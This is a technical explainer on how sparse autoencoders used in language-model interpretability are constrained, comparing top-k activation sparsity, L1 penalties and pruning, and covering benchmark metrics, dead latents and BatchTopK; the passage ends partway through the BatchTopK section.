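# Controlling feature capacity in sparse autoencoders: top-k activation sparsity compared with weight pruning

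## What a sparse autoencoder is and what limits its capacity

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, most often a language model. It takes the numbers that the larger network computes at some layer and rewrites them as a weighted sum of a few directions, chosen from a long list that it learned in training. Many of these directions respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers, so SAEs are a common tool in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally.

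An SAE's capacity, or how much it can express, depends on limits that its designer chooses. A top-k SAE can use only k of its learned directions for any one input. Pruning reduces size by permanently setting weights to zero or deleting whole directions. "Weight pruning" can refer to the weights of the SAE or those of the network under study.

### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a vector of d numbers, called the activation vector. For example, d is 768 in GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model still popular for experiments because it takes little compute to run.

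Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated properties of the text, which researchers call polysemanticity. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In their account, a network represents each feature, meaning a property of the input, as a direction in the space of activations, and it can hold more of these directions than the space has dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with d. Because the angles are not exact, when one feature is present, the activation vector also points slightly along the directions of others. This interference stays low if features are rare, because they seldom occur together.

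Elhage and colleagues' demonstration used five features of unequal importance and a network with only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. They caution that it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

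Polysemanticity does not prove superposition. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to several features because the feature directions, though orthogonal, are not aligned with the neurons. The word "feature" also has more than one meaning. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and tentatively settle on a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "feature" for the SAE's own unit and "concept" for the property it may match. Calling the SAE's unit a "latent" and keeping "feature" for what the studied model represents avoids assuming that the two match.

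### Encoder, decoder and loss

If superposition holds, an activation vector is roughly a sum of a few feature directions out of very many, and an SAE tries to recover that sum. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, write the basic version as two steps:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

Here x is the activation vector, with d entries. The encoder matrix W_enc has m rows of d weights, one row per latent, and multiplying a row by the input measures how far the input points in that row's direction. The encoder subtracts the vector b_pre, which acts as a centre, and the decoder adds it back. The vector b_enc shifts each latent's response up or down, acting as a threshold. ReLU then sets negative values to zero, giving z, the list of m latent activations. The decoder matrix W_dec has m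 columns of d weights, and column j is the direction that latent j adds to the output, in proportion to its activation. The output x̂ is the reconstruction of x.

Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute latent activations times a number λ that the researcher picks. Without the penalty or a substitute, nothing would push z towards zeros, and an SAE with twice as many latents as dimensions could copy x exactly, using one latent for the positive part of each coordinate and one for the negative part. A top-k SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) also list a constraint on the length of the decoder columns as part of the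 standard recipe in *SAEBench*, a widely used evaluation suite for SAEs. Without this constraint, training could lower the penalty without making z sparser, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to match.

Sparsity alone does not limit an SAE's capacity enough. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both describe the extreme case of an SAE with infinitely many latents, only one of which is active at a time. This SAE would be as sparse as possible and could reconstruct every input perfectly by keeping a separate latent for each, but it would reveal nothing about the structure of the inputs.

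### Four quantities that go by the name of capacity

"Capacity" can refer to any of four counts:

- the dictionary size m, which is the total number of latents;
- the active count (L0), the number of latents that are non-zero on one input;
- the number of live latents, those that activate at least now and then over a large dataset, as opposed to dead ones;
- the number of non-zero weights in the encoder and decoder.

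A toy SAE shows that they are separate. Let the activations have four dimensions and let the SAE have eight latents. The encoder then has 32 weights and the decoder 32, or 64 in all, leaving out the biases. Let k be 2. Suppose six latents are live, each of them the strongest on at least one input, while the remaining two never reach the top two. Four changes, each made to this original SAE, move one count apiece:

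| Change | Dictionary size | Active count | Live latents | Non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 6 | 64 |
| Lower k to 1 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 64 |
| Raise the bias of a dead latent until it sometimes fires | 8 | 2 | 7 | 64 |
| Set half of the decoder weights to zero | 8 | 2 | 6 | 48 |
| Add a ninth latent that never fires, and set eight other decoder weights to zero | 9 | 2 | 6 | 64 |

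All six latents here still fire on some input when k is lowered, because each has the largest activation on at least one input. Zeroing decoder weights changes what the latents add to the reconstruction but not which ones fire, because that depends only on the encoder.

Large SAEs can have far fewer working latents than their nominal size suggests. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were live. In their own runs without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died, meaning they did not activate for 10 million tokens. By initializing the encoder better and adding a loss term that reactivates dead latents, they cut the share to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

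The active count is also a poor guide to the number of weights. An SAE with 32,768 latents on GPT-2 small has about 50 million weights. If 64 latents are active on a token, the decoder needs only 64 columns, or about 49,000 weights, to compute the reconstruction. But the encoder must use all 25 million of its weights to determine which 64 latents are active, and the whole SAE must still fit in memory.

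### Capacity as a share of dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, gave the word a formal meaning that matches none of these counts. Their capacity is the fraction of a dimension that a representation spends on one feature. If $w_i$ is the vector that represents feature i, then

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

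The numerator depends on the length of the feature's own vector. The denominator adds up the feature's overlap with every feature, including itself, so interference from other features makes the fraction smaller. A feature at right angles to all others has capacity 1, and a feature the network does not represent has capacity 0. The total capacity over all features cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

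In two dimensions, two features that each have their own axis have capacity 1 each. Four features in opposite pairs have capacity ½ each, and five features whose vectors form a pentagon and have equal length have capacity ⅖ each. The total is 2 in every case, so superposition divides the same two dimensions into smaller shares without adding any.

How much capacity a feature gets depends on how much more capacity would reduce the loss. At the best allocation, a little extra capacity would help every partly represented feature equally. A feature that would benefit more than this already has a full dimension, and one that would benefit less gets no capacity. Scherlis and colleagues solve this exactly for a small model with squared activations. In their solution, a feature with importance $v_i$ gets a full dimension if $v_i > t$, none if $v_i < 2t/(\kappa - 1)$, and a fraction of one in between.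 Here t is a threshold and κ is the kurtosis of the features, which is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. With κ at 5, features share dimensions when their importance lies between t/2 and t. With κ at 21, the range widens to between t/10 and t. With κ at 3 or below, no features share, and each gets a full dimension or none. Sparse features have high kurtosis, which is why sparsity leads to superposition.

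This kind of capacity is a property of the studied model, and no setting of the SAE can raise it. Applying the formula to an SAE's decoder columns still gives a total of at most d, whatever the dictionary size. For 32,768 latents on GPT-2 small, where d is 768, the average is at most 768/32,768, or about 2.3% of a dimension per latent. Dictionary size controls how finely an SAE can describe those d dimensions, and the active count controls how many directions it can use at once.

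### What there is to prune

In work on model compression, weight pruning means zeroing some of the studied model's weights so that it takes less computation to run. The SAE keeps all its weights and latents, but its inputs change because the pruned model computes different activations from the same text. A ReLU SAE may then have more or fewer active latents than before. A top-k SAE still has k active latents, but they may be different ones. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) test whether SAEs that other researchers trained on intact models still work after those models are pruned.

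One can also set individual weights in the SAE to zero, which leaves the dictionary size unchanged. Zeroing an encoder weight changes when a latent fires, whereas in the decoder it changes what that latent adds to the reconstruction.

The remaining option is to delete whole latents, each with its encoder row and decoder column. Every deletion lowers the dictionary size by one and the number of weights by up to 2d. Deleting a dead latent doesn't change the reconstruction of the same data, but if the latent was live, the others have to replace its contribution, which may require further training.

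Any kind of pruning sets weights to zero for every input, whereas the top-k rule sets a latent to zero only on the tokens where it misses the top k. Pruning also differs from ablation, in which researchers temporarily switch off a latent to see what depends on it.

### Measures, and what each can miss

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so every measure of an SAE can only indirectly assess how well it has found them. SAEBench includes eight such measures. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited those intended to measure general quality. He repeated them on the same SAE with new random seeds, tracked their scores during training, and, where possible, tested them on synthetic data built from 16,384 known features.

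The simplest measure looks only at the reconstruction. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the mean squared error by the error one would make by always guessing the average activation x̄:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \mathrm{FVU}$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always predicting the average. Both measures weight each direction by its variance, so error barely rises when an SAE loses a low-variance direction, even if that direction matters a great deal to the model's behaviour. Neither measure is a fair way to compare SAEs of different sizes, because a larger dictionary makes low error easier to reach.

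To see whether the lost part mattered, researchers put x̂ in the place of x, let the language model run on, and record how much worse it predicts the next token. SAEBench reports the result as loss recovered:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0}$$

where $H_{orig}$ is the model's normal cross-entropy loss, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction inserted, and $H_0$ the loss with the activations set to zero. This flatters. Zeroing a layer wrecks the model so thoroughly that even a poor reconstruction looks good next to it. The GPT-4 SAE of Gao and colleagues recovered 98.2% of the loss by this formula. Yet with that SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. Gao and colleagues prefer the compute comparison, and for good reason.

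Averages also hide local faults. Gupte and colleagues note that a score of 0.99 is possible even when 5% of latents are faulty, as long as others compensate. A good score does not require much learning either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stays frozen at random values, and finds that the partly frozen versions score only modestly worse on this kind of measure.

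A separate metric, the automated interpretability score, uses language models to estimate whether latents mean anything to a person. One model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a description of it. A judge model then gets the description and 14 new texts, four that activate the latent and ten random ones, and has to pick out the activating ones. SAEBench does this for 1,000 live latents and scores the judge's accuracy. A judge that picked none would be right about ten of the 14 texts, or 71%, so the useful range of scores is narrower than 0 to 100%.

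The score misses some effects of pruning. It doesn't depend on the decoder, so zeroing decoder weights can't change it. When Chanin shuffled a decoder so that every latent wrote some other latent's direction, the score stayed at 0.790. The score is computed from a sample of live latents, so it includes no penalty for those that pruning removed. Some older versions also give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "stop" scored well.

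A monosemanticity score has a similar aim but doesn't use a verbal description. It measures how similar the inputs that activate a latent are to one another. There is no standard formula, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. One method converts the inputs to vectors with a separate model and averages their pairwise similarity, giving more weight to strong activations. The result depends on what the separate model treats as similar, and it can be high even for a latent that detects only a small part of a feature.

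One form of that last fault is feature absorption, which happens when one feature implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". An SAE trained to activate few latents can activate one fewer on pigs by learning a latent for "pig" and another for "mammal, except pigs". Both may look clean on inspection, even though the second misses pigs. SAEBench tests for absorption with first letters. It finds the main latents for a feature such as "starts with S", using a classifier on the model's activations as the reference, and looks for S-words on which those latents fall short and other latents compensate. If the main latents contribute M along the classifier's direction and the others contribute A, the score for that word is A/(A + M). SAEBench publishes one minus the average, so higher is better. The test covers only spelling, so an SAE could score well and still have absorption among other features,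 such as animals. Chanin left the absorption metric out of his audit because it diagnoses one fault and is not meant to grade the whole SAE.

The other SAEBench measures also start from labelled concepts. Sparse probing picks the few latents that best separate, for instance, French from other text, and trains a classifier on those alone. A version with 113 datasets was the most reliable measure in Chanin's audit, though it too leaves the decoder untested. RAVEL swaps latent values to change one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts about it stay the same. The unlearning test suppresses latents tied to dangerous biology and checks that the model keeps the rest of its knowledge. These tests cover only concepts that someone has labelled, so most of a large dictionary goes untested. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are best at finding concepts nobody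 specified beforehand, and tests of this kind cannot measure that ability.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) asks whether a concept sits in a few latents that one can switch off. The test trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so that it picks up gender along with profession. It then ablates the N latents most tied to gender and measures accuracy on a balanced set:

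$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{abl} - A_{base}}{A_{oracle} - A_{base}}$$

These are the classifier's accuracy after ablation, its accuracy before ablation, and the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. If ablation lifts accuracy from 60% to 74% and the unbiased classifier reaches 95%, SCR is 0.4. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes. It ablates the latents that matter most for one class, then takes the drop in accuracy on that class minus the average drop on the other classes. SAEBench prints the formula with the sign reversed, but its text makes clear that higher is better.

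SCR and TPP both did badly in the audit. With ten latents ablated, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 500 ablated, better SAEs tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.64. TPP with ten latents averaged 0.025 on one standard SAE, and Chanin estimates that two SAEs scored once each would have to differ by about 0.04 for the difference to be meaningful. He advises against using either metric. Gupte and colleagues use both, at ten latents, and argue that together with the reconstruction measures and absorption they cover every way an SAE can fail on a pruned model. The audit makes that claim hard to maintain, but their results are still informative. In the test with the shuffled decoder, SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero and TPP from 0.046 to 0.004, while sparse probing and automated interpretability scores did not change. A collapse in SCR after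 pruning therefore probably reflects real damage, though a difference of 0.02 between two pruning methods could be noise.

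## How the top-k constraint works

The top-k rule already guarantees sparsity, so the training loss of a top-k SAE consists only of the reconstruction error.

### One forward pass

The encoder first computes every latent's pre-activation, its value before the selection:

$$a = W_{enc}(x - b_{pre})$$

Let S be the set of the k latents with the largest pre-activations. Only these contribute to the reconstruction:

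$$z_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } i \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \hat{x} = b_{pre} + \sum_{i \in S} a_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is column i of the decoder matrix. Gao and colleagues left out the encoder bias b_enc because they found that it made no difference to the final error, though training took slightly longer without it. Their code also applies a ReLU, which sets any negative values among the k largest to zero. This makes k an upper bound on the number of active latents, but at reasonable settings the k largest values are almost always positive.

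Suppose an SAE has five latents with pre-activations 3.0, 2.2, 2.1, 0.4 and −1.0. With k at 2, it keeps the two largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the latent activations are 3.0, 2.2, 0, 0 and 0. The third value is zeroed although it is only 0.1 smaller than the second. Because selection depends only on rank, the SAE would keep both 0.3 and 0.2 on an input where those were the two largest pre-activations.

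### One backward pass

Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared length of the error $e = x - \hat{x}$. For a latent in S, with encoder row $w_i$, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2\, z_i\, e \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = -2\,(e \cdot d_i)\,(x - b_{pre})$$

A training step moves against the gradient, so it turns the latent's decoder column towards the error, the part of the input that the reconstruction missed. It also makes the latent respond more strongly to this input if the column points the same way as the error, and more weakly if it points the opposite way.

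For a latent outside S, both gradients are zero. In the example, the first two latents learn from this input and the other three do not, including the one that missed selection by 0.1. The gradient also contains no information about whether the third latent would have been a better choice than the second, because a tiny change in the weights normally does not change the ranking. The ranking changes only as a side effect, when updates to the selected latents (or to the shared vector b_pre) move one pre-activation past another.

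A training step averages the gradient over many tokens (131,072 in most of Gao and colleagues' runs), and a latent receives some gradient if it reaches the top k on any one of them. Because inactive latents are zero, training can skip them everywhere except in the encoder's forward pass, which Gao and colleagues estimate could reduce training compute by up to a factor of six.

### Why an L1 penalty shrinks activations

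Researchers want to limit the number of active features, but they cannot minimize this count by gradient descent because it jumps between whole numbers and has no useful slope. The L1 penalty is a substitute that has a slope, but it penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence.

The effect is easy to calculate if the decoder directions have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other. Each latent then has its own separate problem, which is to choose a non-negative activation z that minimizes $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$. The solution is

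$$z = \max(a - \lambda/2,\; 0)$$

This operation, called soft thresholding, sets every value below λ/2 to zero and subtracts λ/2 from every value above it. With λ at 1, the example becomes 2.5, 1.7, 1.6, 0 and 0. The third latent survives, but all three surviving values are 0.5 too small. The following table compares the two rules on an input whose coordinates along the five directions equal the pre-activations.

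| Rule | Latent activations | Active count | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k with k = 2 | 3.0, 2.2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 5.57 |
| Soft thresholding by 2.1 | 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 14.39 |
| Top-k with k = 3 | 3.0, 2.2, 2.1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1.16 |
| Soft thresholding by 0.5 | 2.5, 1.7, 1.6, 0, 0 | 3 | 1.91 |

Soft thresholding by 0.5 has a lower error than top-k with two latents because it keeps the third latent. When both methods keep the same number of latents, top-k has the lower error. The gap is wider at two latents because soft thresholding can only remove the third latent's activation of 2.1 by subtracting at least 2.1 from the other activations as well.

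Real SAEs have overlapping directions, so the amount of shrinkage differs, but it still occurs. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measured it by comparing the size of the reconstructions with that of unbiased ones. With the L1 penalty, the reconstructions were too small, and they shrank further as λ rose. Scaling the activations back up after training may not fully fix the problem, because the penalty may also have led the SAE to learn worse directions, which rescaling doesn't change. Their gated SAE uses one part of the encoder to select which latents are active and another to estimate their size, and applies the penalty only to the first part.

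To test for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues froze a trained SAE's decoder and its choice of active latents, then searched for the activation values that gave the lowest error. For ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, the best values were larger on average than the encoder's. For top-k SAEs, the corrections were smaller and went equally in both directions. Using the best values closed only part of the gap in error between the two types, so shrinkage can't fully explain why top-k SAEs reconstruct better.

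The other difficulty with λ is that researchers can't know in advance what active count a given value will produce. The count also depends on the studied model, the layer and the dictionary size, so they train several SAEs with different values of λ and measure the active count of each. Gao and colleagues tried five values for their ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small and still had to interpolate between runs to compare the methods at exactly 128 active latents. With top-k, they set k to 128.

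### From image recognition to language models

*k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) used the top-k constraint to learn features for classifying images, before the method was used in interpretability. Its autoencoder used the same weights for encoding and decoding, and its only non-linear step was selecting the k largest activations. Makhzani and Frey trained it on handwritten digits without labels, then trained a simple classifier on the resulting features. With 1,000 hidden units and k = 25, the classifier got 1.35% of the digits wrong, compared with 7.20% from raw pixels and 1.60% for the next-best method they compared, an autoencoder trained on randomly corrupted inputs and hidden units. The error was higher at k = 40 (1.54%) and at k = 10 (2.10%).

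They also asked when picking the k largest activations finds the right units. Suppose the input really is a sum of k dictionary directions, with strengths from $z_1$ (largest) down to $z_k$ (smallest), and let μ be the largest overlap between any two directions in the dictionary. The selection is certain to be correct if

$$k\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2 z_1}$$

Every direction present in the input also raises the activation of the units that overlap with it. As long as the condition holds, this interference cannot raise a unit whose direction is absent above one whose direction is present.

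The guarantee is weak for SAEs of the size now in use. Among 32,768 random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the largest overlap is roughly 0.2, so even with equal strengths the condition holds only up to k = 2. The condition covers the worst case, in which all the interference adds up, and selection can still work when k is well above this limit. Good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE's directions have low overlap or that it has picked the right latents. Makhzani and Frey argued that a trained autoencoder's directions must have low overlap because it reconstructs well, but the condition is sufficient for correct selection, not necessary.

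### How top-k compares with other activation functions

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, brought the method to language models in 2024, and much current practice derives from their recipe. They trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, using passages of 64 tokens. They compared top-k with three alternatives: ReLU with an L1 penalty, gated SAEs, and ProLU, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In the example, a ProLU threshold of 0.5 would keep 3.0, 2.2 and 2.1 at full size. Top-k does the same with a threshold that changes with each input, so that k latents always exceed it.

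With 32,768 latents, top-k had a lower reconstruction error than ReLU and ProLU at the same number of active latents, and about the same error as gated SAEs. Its lead over ReLU grew with dictionary size. When reconstructions from SAEs with 131,072 latents were put back into GPT-2 small, top-k did better than all the alternatives. At 128 active latents, it disturbed the model's predictions less even where the reconstruction error was the same.

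The comparison looks reasonably fair. The team tuned the learning rate and penalty for each alternative, and those SAEs had no more dead latents than the top-k ones, so top-k's advantage did not come from having more latents in use. They are less confident in the GPT-4 version of the last result, though it was in the same direction.

A top-k SAE works best near the k it was trained with. When Gao and colleagues raised k after training, the error kept falling until k was slightly above its original value, then rose substantially. Adding a second loss term, computed with four times as many active latents and weighted by one-eighth, removed the problem but slightly increased the error at the original k. Makhzani and Frey, by contrast, had got their best digit classification result by training with 25 active units and then giving the classifier 75. Extra activations can help a classifier tell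 digits apart even if they would make the reconstruction worse.

### How error depends on k and dictionary size

Since k sets the active count exactly, Gao and colleagues could vary it and the dictionary size m independently. For GPT-4, they fitted the following formula to the FVU of SAEs trained until they stopped improving:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln m - 0.042 \ln k \ln m} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

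The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second does not depend on dictionary size, so it is a floor that extra latents cannot lower. Putting numbers into the formula gives:

| Dictionary size | FVU at k = 32 | FVU at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Unlimited (extrapolation) | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Quadrupling the number of latents lowers the error by about 0.05, and quadrupling the number of active latents lowers it by about 0.08. The part of the error above the floor scales as $m^{-0.16}$ at k = 32 and as $m^{-0.22}$ at k = 128, so enlarging the dictionary helps more when each input can use more of it. The formula holds only when k is far below the number of dimensions d, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches d.

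The floor surprised the team because a large enough SAE could in principle reconstruct anything. They guess that part of every activation vector is close to random noise. In a test on pure noise with 768 dimensions, the error fell as $m^{-0.04}$, more slowly than the roughly $m^{-0.26}$ on GPT-2 small.

Larger dictionaries need more training. For a dictionary of $m$ latents, the number of tokens needed grows roughly as $m^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small and $m^{0.65}$ on GPT-4. Among the models studied, larger ones need larger dictionaries to reach the same error at k = 32. The 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4 was still improving after 40 billion tokens, when training ended for lack of compute.

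### Whether the latents are any good

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the latents matched features that people would expect an SAE to find, since lower error was not the goal. They assembled 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a text is in French or whether a person is a politician. For each task, they trained a one-variable classifier on every latent in turn and kept the best. Top-k SAEs generally scored better than ReLU SAEs, and both did much better than single coordinates of the activation vector. Scores also improved with dictionary size, but a larger dictionary gives the search more latents to choose from, and the team calls the measure noisy.

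Another test used a program that describes a latent as a set of short token patterns with wildcards. It built each description from up to 16 activating examples and checked it on 16 more. At a similar active count, the descriptions of top-k latents matched more than 1.5 times as many of the true activations as those of ReLU latents, with precision at least 0.9 times as high. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that top-k produces fewer stray activations. This fits the mechanism, because a weak response to something unrelated is usually too small to be among the top k. The program can only describe token patterns, so the test can't assess more abstract latents.

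They also looked at what latents do to the model's output. They switched off one latent at a time in GPT-2 small and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed, over 16 positions. If Δ is the list of N changes, the measure is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\|\Delta\|_1}{\|\Delta\|_2}\right)^2$$

This equals the share of scores affected when all affected scores change by the same amount. It was 10–14% for latents and about 60% for single coordinates of the activation vector. Latents therefore have much more specific effects than coordinates, though a tenth of the vocabulary is still many tokens.

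These measures mostly improved with dictionary size, while raising k improved some and worsened others. The team reported that many of the inputs that activated a given latent, especially on GPT-4, still did not fit one recognisable meaning.

### How latents die

A latent that never reaches the top k on any input receives no gradient on any of its weights, so it cannot improve. Makhzani and Frey observed this problem in 2013. At low k, training assigned a few units to whole groups of images early on, then kept reinforcing those units while the rest stayed unchanged. To prevent this, they started with k at 100, so that every unit had a good chance of being selected, and lowered it steadily to 15 over the first half of training.

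Gao and colleagues keep k constant and use two other remedies. The first is an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which gives dead latents a separate task. For each input, the SAE takes the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, usually 512 of them, and uses them to reconstruct the error e that the live latents left. If ê is this second reconstruction, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

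The dead latents now compete only with each other for selection. Those selected receive a gradient towards parts of the input that the SAE currently misses, and as their pre-activations grow, they can return to the ordinary top k. The extra term adds about 10% to training compute. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts it to a model related to the SAE that selects latents across several layers at once.

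The second remedy is to initialize each latent's encoder row parallel to its decoder column. The two can diverge during training. This probably helps because of the encoder gradient described above. If a latent detects one direction but writes an unrelated one, its contribution mostly adds error, so training weakens its response until it drops out of the top k. A latent that writes the direction it detects is useful from the first training step.

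The death rates of up to 90% without remedies and 7% with both come from different SAEs, so they are not a before-and-after comparison. The first SAE had 2 million latents and k = 32 and was trained on GPT-2 small, while the second had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) provides a cleaner test, using SAEs with 9,216 latents trained on text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole passages for search. The auxiliary loss reduced the average number of dead latents from 2,713 (29%) to 38 (0.4%) at k = 64, and from 1,296 to 184 at k = 128. Each setting had only three runs, so the numbers with the loss are uncertain, but the drop is far larger than the noise.

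An older alternative is resampling, which reinitializes dead latents. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) uses a version that picks a random input for each dead latent and computes the SAE's error on it. It then points the latent's decoder column in the direction of that error and sets the encoder row to a tenth of the same vector.

### When the remedies fail

AuxK does not prevent dead latents in every model. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained top-k SAEs with identical settings on many kinds of model. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, while 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure.

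They trace the difference to the average activation vector. In some models, a few coordinates are large and nearly constant whatever the input. A latent whose initial direction points away from this average has a negative pre-activation on every input, and one that points only slightly towards it always ranks below those that point towards it more. Let γ be the length of the average vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For an SAE with m latents, they estimate the share that never reaches the top k on 100,000 inputs, before any training, as

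$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(1 - k/m) - \frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With 8,192 latents, k at 64 and γ at 10, the share is about 98%. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ predicted the ranking of death rates well, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

Latents that start with positive pre-activations but rank too low to be selected usually recover, because the dominant latents shrink during training and stop outranking them. Latents with permanently negative pre-activations recover only once b_pre has learned the average, which is slow when the average is large. AuxK cannot directly revive these latents if it applies a ReLU, because negative pre-activations then get no gradient from AuxK either. In experiments on synthetic data with γ at 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

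The fix for dead latents is to set b_pre to the centre of the data before training begins. On AlphaFold3, this step alone cut the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. Gao and colleagues' recipe already included it, which may partly explain the recipe's success. The fix fails when nearly all the variation lies in a few directions, as in the genomic model Evo1, where 58% of latents stayed dead after training. However, Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead latents for every language model they tried.

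### The active count and the number of latents in use

The results on dead latents show how little k determines about the dictionary as a whole. If exactly k latents are active on every token, and latent j is active on a fraction $f_j$ of tokens, then

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j = k$$

The top-k constraint fixes the number of latents active on each token at k, but not how often each latent is active across tokens. With 32,768 latents and k set to 32, every latent could be active on one token in 1,024, or the same 32 latents could be active on every token while the other 32,736 are dead.

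Trained SAEs fall in between, and some of their latents are active far more often than others. In Gao and colleagues' SAEs on GPT-2 small, the two densest latents were active on about 40% and 35% of tokens, and both tracked a token's position in the passage. A third, for the first token of a passage, was active on about 30%. Together, these three take up about one of the k places on an average token.

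Lowering k gives latents fewer chances to be active and to learn. In the text-embedding SAEs without the auxiliary loss, the share of dead latents was 4% at k = 256, 14% at k = 128 and 29% at k = 64. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that dead latents took much longer to come into use in SAEs with lower k, even with an auxiliary loss, and that some of these SAEs never used all their latents.

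The number of latents counted as live also depends on how many tokens are checked for activations. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, found more apparently dead latents when an average of 15 were active per input, in variants of top-k that share one budget across a batch of inputs. Many of these latents still fired, but too rarely for the test to detect. A published count of live latents is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tokens checked.

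## Letting the number of active latents vary between inputs

A top-k SAE uses the same number of latents for every token, although some tokens are much easier to reconstruct than others. The marker that opens a text is an extreme case because its activation vector is always identical. One latent could in principle reconstruct it, but a top-k SAE with k = 64 uses 64. A token late in a dense technical passage also gets 64, and may need more. Several newer methods let the number of active latents vary, and they differ in what they control instead.

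### Sharing a budget across a batch

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the top-k rule to a whole training batch at once. For a batch of n inputs, the SAE computes every latent's pre-activation on every input, keeps the n × k largest and sets the rest to zero.

Let k be 2 and let the batch consist of two inputs, the first of which is the example from the previous section:

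| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.4 | −1.0 |
| Input B | 0.3 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Suppose BatchTopK has a budget of four activations across two inputs, A and B. The four largest values are 3.0, 2.2 and 2.1 from A and 1.5 from B, so A gets three latents and B gets one. Ordinary top-k would give each input two, dropping A's 2.1 and keeping B's 0.9. If the latents' directions are orthogonal and these values are the inputs' coordinates along them, the total squared error is 2.11 with BatchTopK and 5.71 with top-k.

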